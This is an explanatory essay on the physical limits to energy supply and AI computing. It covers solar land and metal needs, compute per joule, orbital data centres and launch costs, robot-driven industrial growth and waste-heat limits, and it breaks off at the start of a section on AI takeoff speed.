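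About 1 PW is a more useful ceiling than 6 or 60 PW, because few people would want to live with the effects of the higher ones. Covering all the land with solar panels would leave no farms or forests and would cause severe warming. With typical panels on average ground, 1 PW of solar electricity would eventually warm the planet by about 1.2°C, and 6 PW by about 7°C. Even 1 PW would take 25 million square kilometres, about the area of North America. Deserts cover a third of the land, so there is room, but building at that scale would still transform much of the planet, and people might well choose to stop far below it.

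### Which materials would run short

Binder also calculated the materials that a worldwide solar system would need, including overnight storage and power lines. His design uses as little material as possible. Each panel is a plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre in total, that machines roll out and staple to the ground. Its absorbing layers, each half a micrometre thick, are made of perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. Batteries store energy for the night by turning rust into iron, and release it by letting the iron rust again.

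The table gives the material needed for each level of average power, in millions of tonnes. Binder takes the figures for reserves and resources of these metals from the US Geological Survey.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 or less | no figure |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
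| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | no figure |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,500 | 164,000 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |

Demand for caesium and iodine, both used in the perovskite, would be the first to exceed present reserves, at about 60 and 70 TW respectively. Seawater contains an enormous amount of iodine, though extracting it would cost more than mining. Caesium is harder to find elsewhere, but only the absorbing layers need it, and Binder expects designs without it to work. Silicon cells need neither element and could be used if perovskites fail altogether. Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust, but silicon panels take much more energy to produce.

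Demand for tin would exceed reserves at about 480 TW. Some of the tin goes into a very thin oxide layer that collects electrons, a job titanium dioxide does in many laboratory cells. Demand for nickel, which Binder does not single out as a constraint, would exceed reserves at about 540 TW and the low end of known resources at 1.4 PW. Most of the nickel is in the batteries, so a different kind of battery or less storage would reduce demand.

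Copper matters most because the cables that collect the panels' current and the converters that raise its voltage both depend on it. In Binder's table, the copper needed would exceed known resources at 1.7 PW, when panels would cover little more than a quarter of the land, although he concludes that copper would become scarce only once they covered most of it. The Geological Survey has estimated that undiscovered deposits hold another 3.5 billion tonnes, which would raise the limit to about 5.7 PW, slightly less than panels covering all the land would supply. Aluminium could also replace much of the copper in cables and transformers, as it already does in long-distance power lines.

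The copper limit depends heavily on how much copper the design uses per megawatt. A present-day solar farm contains about 5.5 tonnes of copper per megawatt of rated output, or roughly 22 tonnes per megawatt of average output. Binder's system uses about 0.9 tonnes. Solar farms that used as much copper per megawatt as today's would exhaust known copper resources at about 70 TW.

His design also lasts only one year, because he wants panels that machines can produce quickly. To stay the same size, a system would have to recycle nearly all its material every year. If it lost 5 percent of its copper each time, a 1 PW system would need 44 million tonnes of new copper annually, nearly twice what mines now produce. Longer-lived panels would avoid most of that loss but take more material to build.

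In the Forethought interview, Binder argues that scarcity of raw materials is not a hard barrier to growth. That is probably right up to around 100 TW, with some substitution for caesium and iodine. Between 100 TW and 1 PW, whether it holds depends on designs that use less material, thorough recycling and replacements for several metals at once. Miners could also turn to poorer ores, but ordinary rock contains only about 0.006 percent copper, so getting one tonne from it would mean processing about 17,000 tonnes of rock, compared with about 200 today. Grinding that much rock would take a great deal of energy.

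### How much computing this power could run

The table multiplies four levels of power by three levels of efficiency, all for 8-bit numbers, and gives the results in FLOP per second. The first column uses roughly the efficiency of the best chips now. The second uses an efficiency 200 times higher, based on Forethought's rounded estimate of how much CMOS could still improve. The third uses Forethought's estimate from the Landauer limit.

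| Power | 10¹³ FLOP per joule | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule | 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 GW (all data centres in 2025) | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 TW | 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 100 TW | 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10³³ |
| 1 PW | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³⁴ |

These are upper bounds, because they assume that all the power goes to AI chips running at their peak rate. A data centre today may need 2.5 watts for each watt that its chips use. The first entry is also higher than the computing AI had in 2025, since AI used only about a third of data-centre electricity and many of its chips were older. The last column is the least realistic, because it assumes chips that erase almost none of their intermediate results.

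If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as Forethought's figures imply, today's chips running on 1 PW could do as much computing as 10 trillion brains, or about 1,200 for each person. The brain's rate is very uncertain, so the number of brains is much less certain than the number of operations the chips could perform.

Shulman's energy budget avoids this difficulty by counting watts. A brain uses about 20 watts and a body about 100, so a million watts per person could run 50,000 computers as efficient as the brain, or 10,000 human-sized robots as efficient as the body. Shulman values the mental work at $100 an hour. At that rate, a machine working every hour of the year would do about $876,000 worth of work, and 50,000 of them about $44 billion worth, though Shulman gives the total as more than $50 billion. Nobody would pay those wages once such labour was so plentiful, so the sum is better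 read as a measure of how much work the machines could do than as a forecast of income.

The budget also depends on his high ceiling on power. At 1 PW, each person's share would be about 120 kilowatts, enough for 6,000 brain-like computers at 20 watts each if nothing else used electricity. It is also unsettled whether computers can match the brain at that wattage. Today's chips would need about 100 watts for 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, not counting cooling and other overhead.

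A 2025 Forethought note put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 percent and suggested that this could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent. Together with the 3,000-fold rise in energy capture, that would allow 300,000 times as much power for AI chips. This is about 5.5 orders of magnitude, though the note gives it as about 5.

AI has already used up some of that room for growth. AI-focused data centres used about 0.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, and Gartner's forecast implies about 0.7 percent in 2026 once cooling is included. Reaching 10 to 30 percent would now take a rise of about 14-fold to 43-fold. Multiplying that by the same factor of 3,000 gives 4.6 to 5.1 orders of magnitude, so Forethought's rounded figure still holds. If all electricity were capped at 1 PW, AI's 10 to 30 percent would be 100 to 300 TW. That is 4,000 to 12,000 times its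 present power, or only about 4 orders of magnitude.

Most of the uncertainty in the final computing total comes from efficiency. The power ceilings differ by a factor of 60, from about 1 PW, where heat becomes a serious problem, to Forethought's 60 PW. The efficiency ceilings in the table differ by a factor of 15,000, and reversible computing might exceed the highest of them. But if chips remain CMOS, efficiency can rise only about 200-fold, while raising data centres' power from 55 GW to 100 TW would multiply computing by 1,800. Most of the growth would then have to come from building power plants.

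## Whether computers in orbit avoid the limits

Several companies want to put AI computers on satellites, which need no land, cooling water or grid connection. Satellites would avoid the queues for grid connections and the refusals of local permission that delay data centres on the ground. But companies would have to launch every kilogram by rocket, protect the chips from radiation, and manage without technicians on site.

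### Sunlight without nights

The favoured orbit is a dawn–dusk sun-synchronous one, which passes close to both poles and follows the line between day and night. Solar panels there can face the sun almost all the time, so the satellites need few batteries. A Google design study by Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, estimates that a panel in this orbit can receive up to eight times as much sunlight a year as one at middle latitudes on the ground. Compared with panels in Texas, which average a quarter of their rated output, the advantage is closer to fivefold. The study estimates that this band of low orbits has room for terawatts of computing.

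### Cooling in a vacuum

People often assume that space cools computers easily because it is cold. But a vacuum is an excellent insulator, which is why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot. A satellite has no air or water to carry its heat away, so it can lose heat only by radiating it. For a flat panel that radiates from both sides,

heat per square metre = 2 × ε × σ × T⁴

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and ε is the emissivity, the share of a perfectly black surface's radiation that the panel achieves. At 60°C (333 kelvin) and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre of panel sheds about 1.25 kilowatts. A 1 GW data centre would therefore need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiator. It would need somewhat more in practice, because infrared from the Earth adds about 100 watts per square metre in low orbit, and a white surface turned towards the sun would absorb some 200 more.

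A hotter radiator can be smaller because it sheds more heat per square metre. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) starts from Elon Musk's claim that GPUs are designed to run at 370 kelvin (97°C). A radiator at that temperature sheds 50% more heat than one of the same size at 60°C, and 40 kilowatts would need only 19 square metres of two-sided panel. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores emissivity and absorbed heat. It also assumes the radiator is as hot as the chips, but the radiator must be cooler for heat to flow into it.

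A detailed design in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) is more conservative. Water carries heat from the chips to a 2-by-3-metre panel that weighs about 5 kilograms and sheds about 2 kilowatts, with the electronics at about 80°C. That is only about 330 watts per square metre, so shedding 1 GW would take 3 square kilometres of panels.

Even so, cooling does not rule out computing in orbit. Solar panels that are 30 percent efficient would have to cover about 2.5 square kilometres to supply the same gigawatt, so the radiators would not necessarily be the largest part of the structure. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the solar panels and using the panels themselves as radiators. This is physically possible because a panel that absorbs 90 percent of the sunlight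 and radiates freely from both sides settles at about 60°C in low orbit, even if chips mounted on it use all of its electricity.

### What has flown

Google's Project Suncatcher has put one prototype satellite into orbit. It was built with the Earth-imaging company Planet and launched on 1 October 2026 with four of Google's TPU chips. On 30 October, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit. This was a first only for TPUs, since Starcloud, an American start-up, had launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025.

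Google's Suncatcher satellite ran Gemma 4, a small Google language model, in orbit and produced a haiku. The satellite generates at most 1 kilowatt and can run only one of its four chips at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*. Rojas (2026), *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, gives a limit of 15 minutes and attributes it to heat. Rojas also reports that the radiators are among the heaviest parts, and that Travis Beals, who leads the project, called the flight "a very minimal test". Google plans a year of experiments and, in 2027, two more satellites joined by laser links.

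SpaceX's plans are far larger. In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses US satellites, authorised it to deploy up to a million satellites carrying AI chips. Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* says the first are to be deployed by 2033, and Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) says the licence requires all of them by 2040. SpaceX's Starlink network, the largest in orbit, has just over 10,000 satellites. Satellites in low orbit last about five years, so keeping a million in orbit would require launching about 550 a day.

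*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that SpaceX's application specifies 100 GW of new AI computing capacity a year. A million satellites with 100 kilowatts each, about what van Berkel estimates for the next Starlink model, would supply 100 GW in total. Adding 100 GW every year for five years with a million satellites would require about 500 kilowatts per satellite. In a May 2026 filing to the US securities regulator, which van Berkel quotes, SpaceX warned that its timeline depends on "unproven or new innovations". SpaceX's rival Blue Origin has applied for 51,600 data-centre satellites.

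### Radiation and repair

Before launching any chips, Agüera y Arcas's team at Google aimed a proton beam at a TPU and its memory to imitate the radiation in low orbit. The team expects a chip behind shielding equivalent to a centimetre of aluminium to absorb about 150 rads (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or 750 over five years. The memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, and the other tests ran correctly up to 15,000. These results support a five-year life in that orbit. But the tether design, at 1,600 kilometres, is expected to receive about 1,000 rads a year, so the same memory would reach 2,000 rads in about two years.

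A single particle can also flip a bit without warning. The TPU made about one of these silent errors per 17 rads, or nine a year. Google's team consider that acceptable for answering users, since at one answer a second it would spoil about one answer in three million. Training is more vulnerable because many chips work on one result. In a run with 100,000 chips, a silent error would occur about every 36 seconds. Software can catch some of these errors, but Google's team say the effect on training needs more study.

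Technicians replace failed chips on Earth, but in orbit the simplest remedy is to launch spares, which adds weight. Any chip still working when its satellite reaches the end of its life is lost.

### Why training is harder than answering questions

A large model can answer questions on a few racks, and van Berkel thinks a single satellite could soon run one. Only the questions and answers would then have to travel between the satellite and the ground.

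Training a leading AI system takes thousands of racks that constantly share results. In van Berkel's model, each rack holds a copy of the system, works through different text and averages its corrections with all the others. He compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each joined to its neighbours by laser links like Starlink's, and calculated how much data could cross from one half of each network to the other. The ground network could carry 28,800 terabytes a second, while the satellites could carry 10 in a cube formation or 2.25 in a flat sheet. Since the racks do about 500,000 operations for each byte that has to cross, the cube could train at about 1/400 of the ground system's speed.

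Google proposes flying the satellites close together, because a laser beam spreads less over a short distance and delivers more signal. Its example is a cluster of 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central one, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart and links about 100 times faster than Starlink's. A bench test reached 800 gigabits a second in each direction, about a twelfth of the goal. In van Berkel's cube, links at the full speed would raise the limit to about a quarter of the ground system's training speed, before counting the longer delays. He calls cost-effective training of leading models in orbit within two to three years "not credible" and considers even ten years optimistic. He describes his model as crude, but the gap is wide enough that sizeable errors would not close it.

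### The launch price that breaks even

Google's team compared the cost of launching a kilowatt of solar power with the cost of buying a kilowatt of electricity on the ground. A current Starlink satellite weighs 575 kilograms, generates an estimated 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. Its launch cost per kilowatt per year is therefore

(575 kg × price per kg) ÷ (28 kW × 5 years) ≈ 4.1 × price per kg

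US data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for each kilowatt of electricity they use. On this measure, computing in orbit breaks even at launch prices between about $140 and $740 per kilogram.

A satellite full of computers may weigh more per kilowatt than a Starlink satellite. In the cost study *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), each extra $1,000 per kilowatt spent on communications lowers the affordable price of building and launching a satellite by about $25 per kilogram, which implies a weight of 40 kilograms per kilowatt. The table uses both this weight and Starlink's.

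| Launch price per kg | Basis | Starlink weight, $ per kW per year | 40 kg per kW, $ per kW per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,600 | Falcon 9 price used by Google's team | 14,700 | 28,800 |
| $300 | Mid-2030s, slower growth in launches | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| $200 | Mid-2030s, sustained growth in launches | 810 | 1,600 |
| $60 | SpaceX's possible cost with Starship parts reused ten times | 240 | 480 |

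The launch prices projected for the 2030s assume that SpaceX's price per kilogram will keep falling, as it has so far, by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. Reaching $200 per kilogram by about 2035 would take another 370,000 tonnes of launches, or about 180 flights a year of Starship, SpaceX's new giant rocket. At Starlink's weight per kilowatt, that mass would put only 18 GW in orbit, while the IEA expects companies to install about 20 GW of AI servers a year on the ground by 2030.

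Google's comparison also favors orbit, because the price of electricity on the ground includes the cost of building the power station, while the orbital figure leaves out the cost of building the satellite. Every $100 per kilogram of building cost adds about $400 per kilowatt per year, so building a satellite for $500 per kilogram, not counting its chips, would alone cost two-thirds as much as the highest ground price. *Orbital Data Centers* counts launch and construction together and concludes that orbital computing for ordinary users competes only if satellites are light, long-lived and busy, exchange little data with the ground, and are very cheap to build and launch.

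Musk expects orbit to become the cheapest place for AI computing by about 2028. Cheap sunlight alone cannot make it the cheapest, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. By van Berkel's figures, free power would cut the cost of building a 1 GW site and powering it for five years by only 5 to 8 percent. Avoiding the wait for a grid connection may be worth more than that, if there are no long waits for rockets and satellites.

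### Who bears the other costs

Satellites burn up in the atmosphere at the end of their lives and leave aluminium oxide dust. Van Berkel cites a simulation by US government scientists in which 10,000 tonnes of re-entering satellites a year changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by 1.5°C and altered the ozone hole. Musk has spoken of launching a million tonnes a year, all of which would eventually come down. Satellites also glow in infrared and leak radio signals that interfere with telescopes, and debris from one collision in a tight formation could destroy neighbouring satellites. The companies' price comparisons don't account for any of these problems.

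### Whether the heat comes back

Zhu and Zhu argue that moving computers off the planet would keep their heat out of the biosphere, but that this helps only if each one computes for long enough to make up for the heat of its own launch. Google's estimate of the minimum fuel cost, $8 per kilogram launched, implies burning about 5.6 kilograms of methane for each kilogram, which releases roughly 280 million joules. At that rate, a satellite weighing 20 kilograms per kilowatt would take only about 65 days to give off as much heat as its launch.

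Low orbit itself is the larger problem. At 650 kilometres, the Earth fills much of the sky, and about a quarter of the infrared from a sun-facing panel in a dawn–dusk orbit strikes the planet. Panels that are 22 to 30 percent efficient absorb 3 to 4 watts of sunlight per watt of electricity, so between 0.7 and 1 watt reaches the Earth, nearly all of it from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet. Solar panels on average ground add about 0.8 watts per watt of electricity, so low orbit has no clear advantage, although the atmosphere would absorb some of the infrared at high altitude, where it warms the surface less. In geostationary orbit, at 36,000 kilometres, less than 1 percent of the infrared would strike the Earth, but getting there takes more fuel, and signals take longer to travel.

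Beaming power from orbit to computers on the ground would add at least 1 watt of heat for each watt delivered, which is more than ground-based solar panels add but less than thermal power stations do. Running the computers in orbit and sending down only their results avoids this heat.

The largest gains would come from collecting sunlight much farther from Earth. Forethought estimates that capturing all the energy the sun emits would allow about nine orders of magnitude more growth than solar power on Earth. The sun emits 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, about two billion times what the Earth intercepts. If 1 PW is a more realistic ceiling for the Earth than Forethought's 60 PW, the possible growth is closer to 11.6 orders of magnitude.

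Using all of the sun's output would mean surrounding the sun with collectors. At the Earth's distance, collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre would together weigh almost as much as Mercury. A millionth of the sun's output would still be over 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Rockets from Earth could not support even a small part of this. Keeping 1 PW of satellites in orbit, at Starlink's weight per watt and lifetime, would mean launching 4 billion tonnes a year. The launches would release a modest amount of heat, about 35 TW, but if they burned fossil methane they would also emit some 60 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 1.5 times what people emit now. Growth on that scale would need fuel made without fossil carbon, or factories that build the collectors from material already in space.

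## How fast energy supply could grow if machines built it

Even a few hundred terawatts is many times the world's present energy use. At the historical growth rate of 2.1 percent a year, energy use doubles only every 33 years. Growth is slow partly because people have to build and run the power plants, mines and factories, and workers can't be manufactured. If robots controlled by AI could do all of this work, including making more robots, the number of human workers would no longer limit growth.

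In his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, who calculated the metals a worldwide solar power system would need, estimates how fast such an economy could grow.

### An economy that copies itself

Binder starts from input-output tables, in which a government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a summary for general readers, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the US tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and adds official figures on each industry's buildings and equipment and how quickly they wear out.

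Suppose every industry grows at the same rate, g, and nobody consumes anything. Each industry's output then has to cover three uses:

output = goods that industries use up + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

The highest g at which every industry can meet this condition is the fastest the whole economy can grow. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it. In the simplest case, an economy has 100 machines that make 90 machines' worth of goods a year. Production uses up 30, and 10 replace machines that wear out. The other 50 are added to the stock of machines, so g is 0.5 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g, or about 1.4 years.

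Labour still costs something in this model, because robots and chips have to replace the workers. Binder assumes a humanoid robot costs $30,000. Working nearly all the time, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one server with eight GPUs can replace over a hundred workers.

The table shows how the growth rate falls as Binder adds these and other costs. In the first column, factories run around the clock except during maintenance, and in the second they never stop.

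| Costs included | Around the clock, with maintenance | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 a year (doubles in 10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| + robots and computers | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| + twice the equipment for mining and fuel extraction | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| + construction delays | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| + some output going to consumers | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

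A robot economy would probably fall between the two columns, so Binder's main result is about one doubling a year. Data for other rich countries give similar rates. He writes in his summary that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate much, but in his own figures this lengthens the doubling time in the first column from 11 months to 18. Estimates of how much computing a brain does are also uncertain by far more than a factor of ten.

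These rates also assume that the economy already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of US output today and would make up 17 percent in that mix. The shift would take years. Binder finds that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

Production methods from 2017 suit a world where human labour is expensive. Binder also calculated how fast the economy could grow with the best methods that companies use now or have used since 1947. Old methods help because labour would be cheap if machines did the work, and a steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less equipment per tonne. Binder left out the offices, payroll services and drivers' cabs that exist only for human workers, and assumed that weaker factories would close part of the gap with the best ones. He also allowed for cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

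His central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The slower end has more support. He gets 1.12 a year by removing what only humans need and borrowing old methods only for goods he could compare directly in physical units. The faster end depends on how much lighter and cheaper each kind of equipment could become, which Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, estimated without measurements.

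Delays also matter more when growth is fast. If an economy would grow at rate a without delays, and new equipment takes L years to start working, then

g = a × e^(−gL)

With *a* = 2 per year and a six-month delay, the economy grows at only 1.13 per year. Doubling *a* to 4 raises the growth rate to only 1.7 per year.

### Energy payback as a speed limit

Energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. A solar panel that takes 100 million joules to make and yields 10 million a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if all its output went into making more panels, and everything else were free, the number of panels could grow by at most a tenth a day. In general,

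fastest possible growth rate = 1 ÷ payback time

Binder calculated a similar payback time for every industry, defined as how long its equipment takes to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, including what its suppliers need. With today's mix of fuels, the payback time is about 40 days for oil and gas extraction, 30 for electricity and 29 for machine tools. If the economy ran entirely on electricity from present-day solar farms, the payback time for electricity would rise to 1.6 years, by far the longest of any industry, while machine tools would stay at 29 days.

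If a payback time of 1.6 years were the only limit, growth could reach 0.64 a year. The economy also has to expand all its other industries, which lowers the maximum to 0.48, or a doubling every 17 months. With the present fuel mix the maximum would be 1.15, but growth on that scale would release enormous amounts of carbon dioxide. A separate calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives 0.45 for solar farms with four hours of battery storage and 0.50 for nuclear power, both at projected 2030 costs. Four hours of storage would not last the night, so a solar economy would grow more slowly than 0.45 unless storage became much cheaper.

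### Solar panels that last one year

Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubled every two months, everything built by a given date would make up only 1/64 of the total a year later, so durability would matter little. This is why Binder's minimal solar power system is designed to last only one year.

A square metre of panel takes about 4.1 million joules to make and delivers about 3.5 million joules a day. It therefore pays back its own energy in about 1.2 days. Collecting the power, storing some of it overnight and sending it 1,000 kilometres adds much more:

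- panels, including extra ones to make up for losses: 1.8 days
- cables, converters and the transmission line: 6.6 days
- iron batteries: 2.0 days

This adds up to 10.4 days. Placing users next to the panels would cut it to 4.3 days, and sending the power 3,000 kilometres would raise it to 28 days. Data centres can move to the power more easily than most users can, since they only have to send out data.

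Binder cautions against relying on the precise numbers, but he considers a payback time of roughly ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread over many materials and parts. Better technology could not shorten it below 3.4 days for the 1,000-kilometre design, because turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Nobody has yet made the type of solar cell in his design on a large commercial scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours. The catalyst matters less, since a simpler one would lower the battery's efficiency only from about 55 to 50 percent.

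A payback time of 10.4 days alone would allow a doubling every week. But the factories that make the panels, cables and batteries also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy most of them are new and have had little time to earn that energy back. A cell for smelting aluminium, for example, has to run for 16 days before as much energy has gone into its aluminium as went into building the cell. Binder made similar estimates for 36 processes. When he adds them up, the payback time itself depends on the growth rate:

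payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × growth rate per day

Since the growth rate is at most 1 divided by the payback time, it settles at about 0.054 a day, a doubling every 13 days. Adding the time to build the factories and process the materials raises the doubling time to 16 days. Transport and other waiting between steps slow growth further. Across four versions of the design, with up to 12 days of waiting at each step, the shortest doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month. With factories as heavily equipped as today's, the shortest doubling time would be 32 days.

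The weakest part of this estimate is the time needed to build the factories. Most would take two to three weeks to build and start, according to figures that Binder again got from Claude. Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which he uses as an example of unusually fast construction, took 168 days. An economy that doubled every 16 days would double ten times in that period. Growth at this pace therefore depends on robots building far faster than anyone has so far.

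### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, also estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year once AI controls them as well as people control their bodies. It reaches that estimate using two methods.

The first method is based on factories. US manufacturers in 2022 had about twice as much physical capital as the value they added that year, so they would need about two years to add value equal to their capital. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less. The second method is based on a single robot. If it costs $100,000 and does the work of six average labourers earning $40,000 a year each, it pays for itself in five months. The robots would eventually need new factories, built quickly, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI labour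 in design and planning lowers it to about one year.

This agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar thank him and a colleague for suggesting the factory method. Elsewhere in their note, Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time at "a few years". Binder also cites an Epoch AI study of the supply of robot parts that found doubling times of 10 to 16 months for comparable, mature kinds of robot.

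Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up, because products become cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. They estimate that the robot population would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If that continued until robots used 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, the final doubling time would be from a few days to less than a second. They put more trust in a comparison with fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. They therefore suggest days or weeks as the shortest doubling time.

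Binder's payback calculation rules out the fastest of these extrapolations for an economy that runs on solar panels. Even with the least energy that chemistry allows, no storage and no long-distance lines, such an economy would need most of a day to double. The calculation is consistent with doubling in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that robots would not be the only constraint, since some other kind of equipment might become cheaper more slowly and limit overall growth.

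### How soon growth would reach the heat limit

Waste heat would warm the planet by 1°C if energy use rose to about 85 times its present level, or about 33 times if climate feedbacks are included. Those increases amount to 6.4 and 5 doublings. The table shows how long they would take at different growth rates.

| Growth | Doubling time | 33-fold | 85-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average since 1964, 2.1 percent a year | 33 years | 170 years | 210 years |
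| Present-day solar farms, 0.48 a year | 17 months | 7 years | 9 years |
| Best methods used so far, 1 to 2 a year | 4–8 months | 2–3.5 years | 2–4.5 years |
| Minimal solar system | 10–30 days | 2–5 months | 2–6 months |

The times in the last three rows start when an automated economy has the right mix of industries. If the first two doublings took four years and two years, as in Binder's transition model, the 9 years would become about 12. If all the new energy were solar, it would take about 830 TW of electricity to cause the same warming. That is eight doublings from today's level, which would take 11.5 years at a growth rate of 0.48 a year.

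With full automation, the heat limit could matter within a decade or two, rather than in the 23rd century as it would at the historical growth rate. Because the oceans delay warming, fast growth could also push energy use past any agreed limit long before the resulting warming became apparent.

Such growth would also need enough minerals and enough demand for the output. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, according to Binder. Growing 33-fold or 85-fold would therefore need another source of demand, such as AI computing or an arms race.

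### Why growth might be slower

All these models describe what machines could do if nothing else limited them. In September 2026 Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on an online forum, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because an input-output table can show that nothing physical prevents a yearly doubling, but not whether anyone will build the robots or allow them to spread.

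The models assume, first, that machines can do every task in production. The economists Jones and Tonetti found that this matters a great deal. They calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, 87 percent of the growth in US private-sector productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost, because the tasks that machines could not do would have held back the rest.

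Binder replies that a few remaining tasks would cause only a delay. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects that machines could do that task too by then. If people can retrain that easily, this works for the first four doublings of output. Reaching the heat limit takes a 33-fold rise, or about five doublings, so the last few tasks would have to be automated before then. Standard growth models predict faster growth once machines replace labour, but Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* considers this strong rather than conclusive evidence, because other bottlenecks may already be limiting growth.

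Chips are a likely bottleneck, and they matter most for AI. One reader of the series argued that chip production might be too complex to double every year, however much money companies spent on it. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs and that a larger industry can make up for long production times, but said he had not studied the question in detail. He assumes that the research needed to create the AI and the robots is complete, and that AI needs about as much computing as a brain.

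Binder's answer is more convincing for a yearly doubling than for a monthly one. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in the factory. If the economy doubled every 16 days, it would grow about fiftyfold while a chip was being made. Even if robots cut the time to 30 days, the economy would almost quadruple. Power plants could then multiply faster than the computers meant to use them, and Binder says that chips and robots may limit growth more than energy does.

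The models also leave out most political and legal obstacles. Binder's faster estimates assume no regulatory delays, though a grid connection can now take five to ten years. He accepts that regulation would slow growth but doubts that it could stop it. He argues that if one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and that if the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base.

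That argument is strong for the early doublings, because a small area can hold a lot of new industry. Covering all of Texas with Binder's panels would supply about 28 TW, more than the world's present energy use. The argument weakens as growth approaches the heat limit. Supplying 830 TW would take about 21 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of the United States, so the builders would need the consent of several of the largest countries or have to build at sea.

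## What the limits imply for the speed of AI progress

A ceiling on the planet's power supply mainly limits how capable AI could become. It has much less effect on how quickly AI improves, because AI can improve a great deal without using more power. Researchers use the term "takeoff speed" for how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The fastest case they discuss is an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress accelerates as a result.

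### Three feedback loops

Forethought describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods, better data and better ways of using a finished model. In the chip technology loop, it designs more efficient chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more of them. Forethought estimates how far each loop could raise effective compute, a measure that counts software improvements as well as hardware.

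Forethought estimates how far software could improve by comparing the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime of learning with the 10²⁹ FLOP it guessed, in March 2025, that training the then-unreleased GPT-6 would take. If an operation in a chip were as useful as one in a brain, software would have to improve by five orders of magnitude for AI to learn as efficiently as a person. Better data and algorithms could add four to ten more, since people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution is a blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12. This is its least certain figure because it depends on a guess about GPT-6's training compute and a loose comparison between chips and brains.

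Adding chip efficiency up to the Landauer limit (about 6 orders of magnitude) and chip production (about 5 on Earth, and 9 more with all the sun's output) gives these totals:

| Loops at work | Rise in effective compute | Rise in AI's power use |
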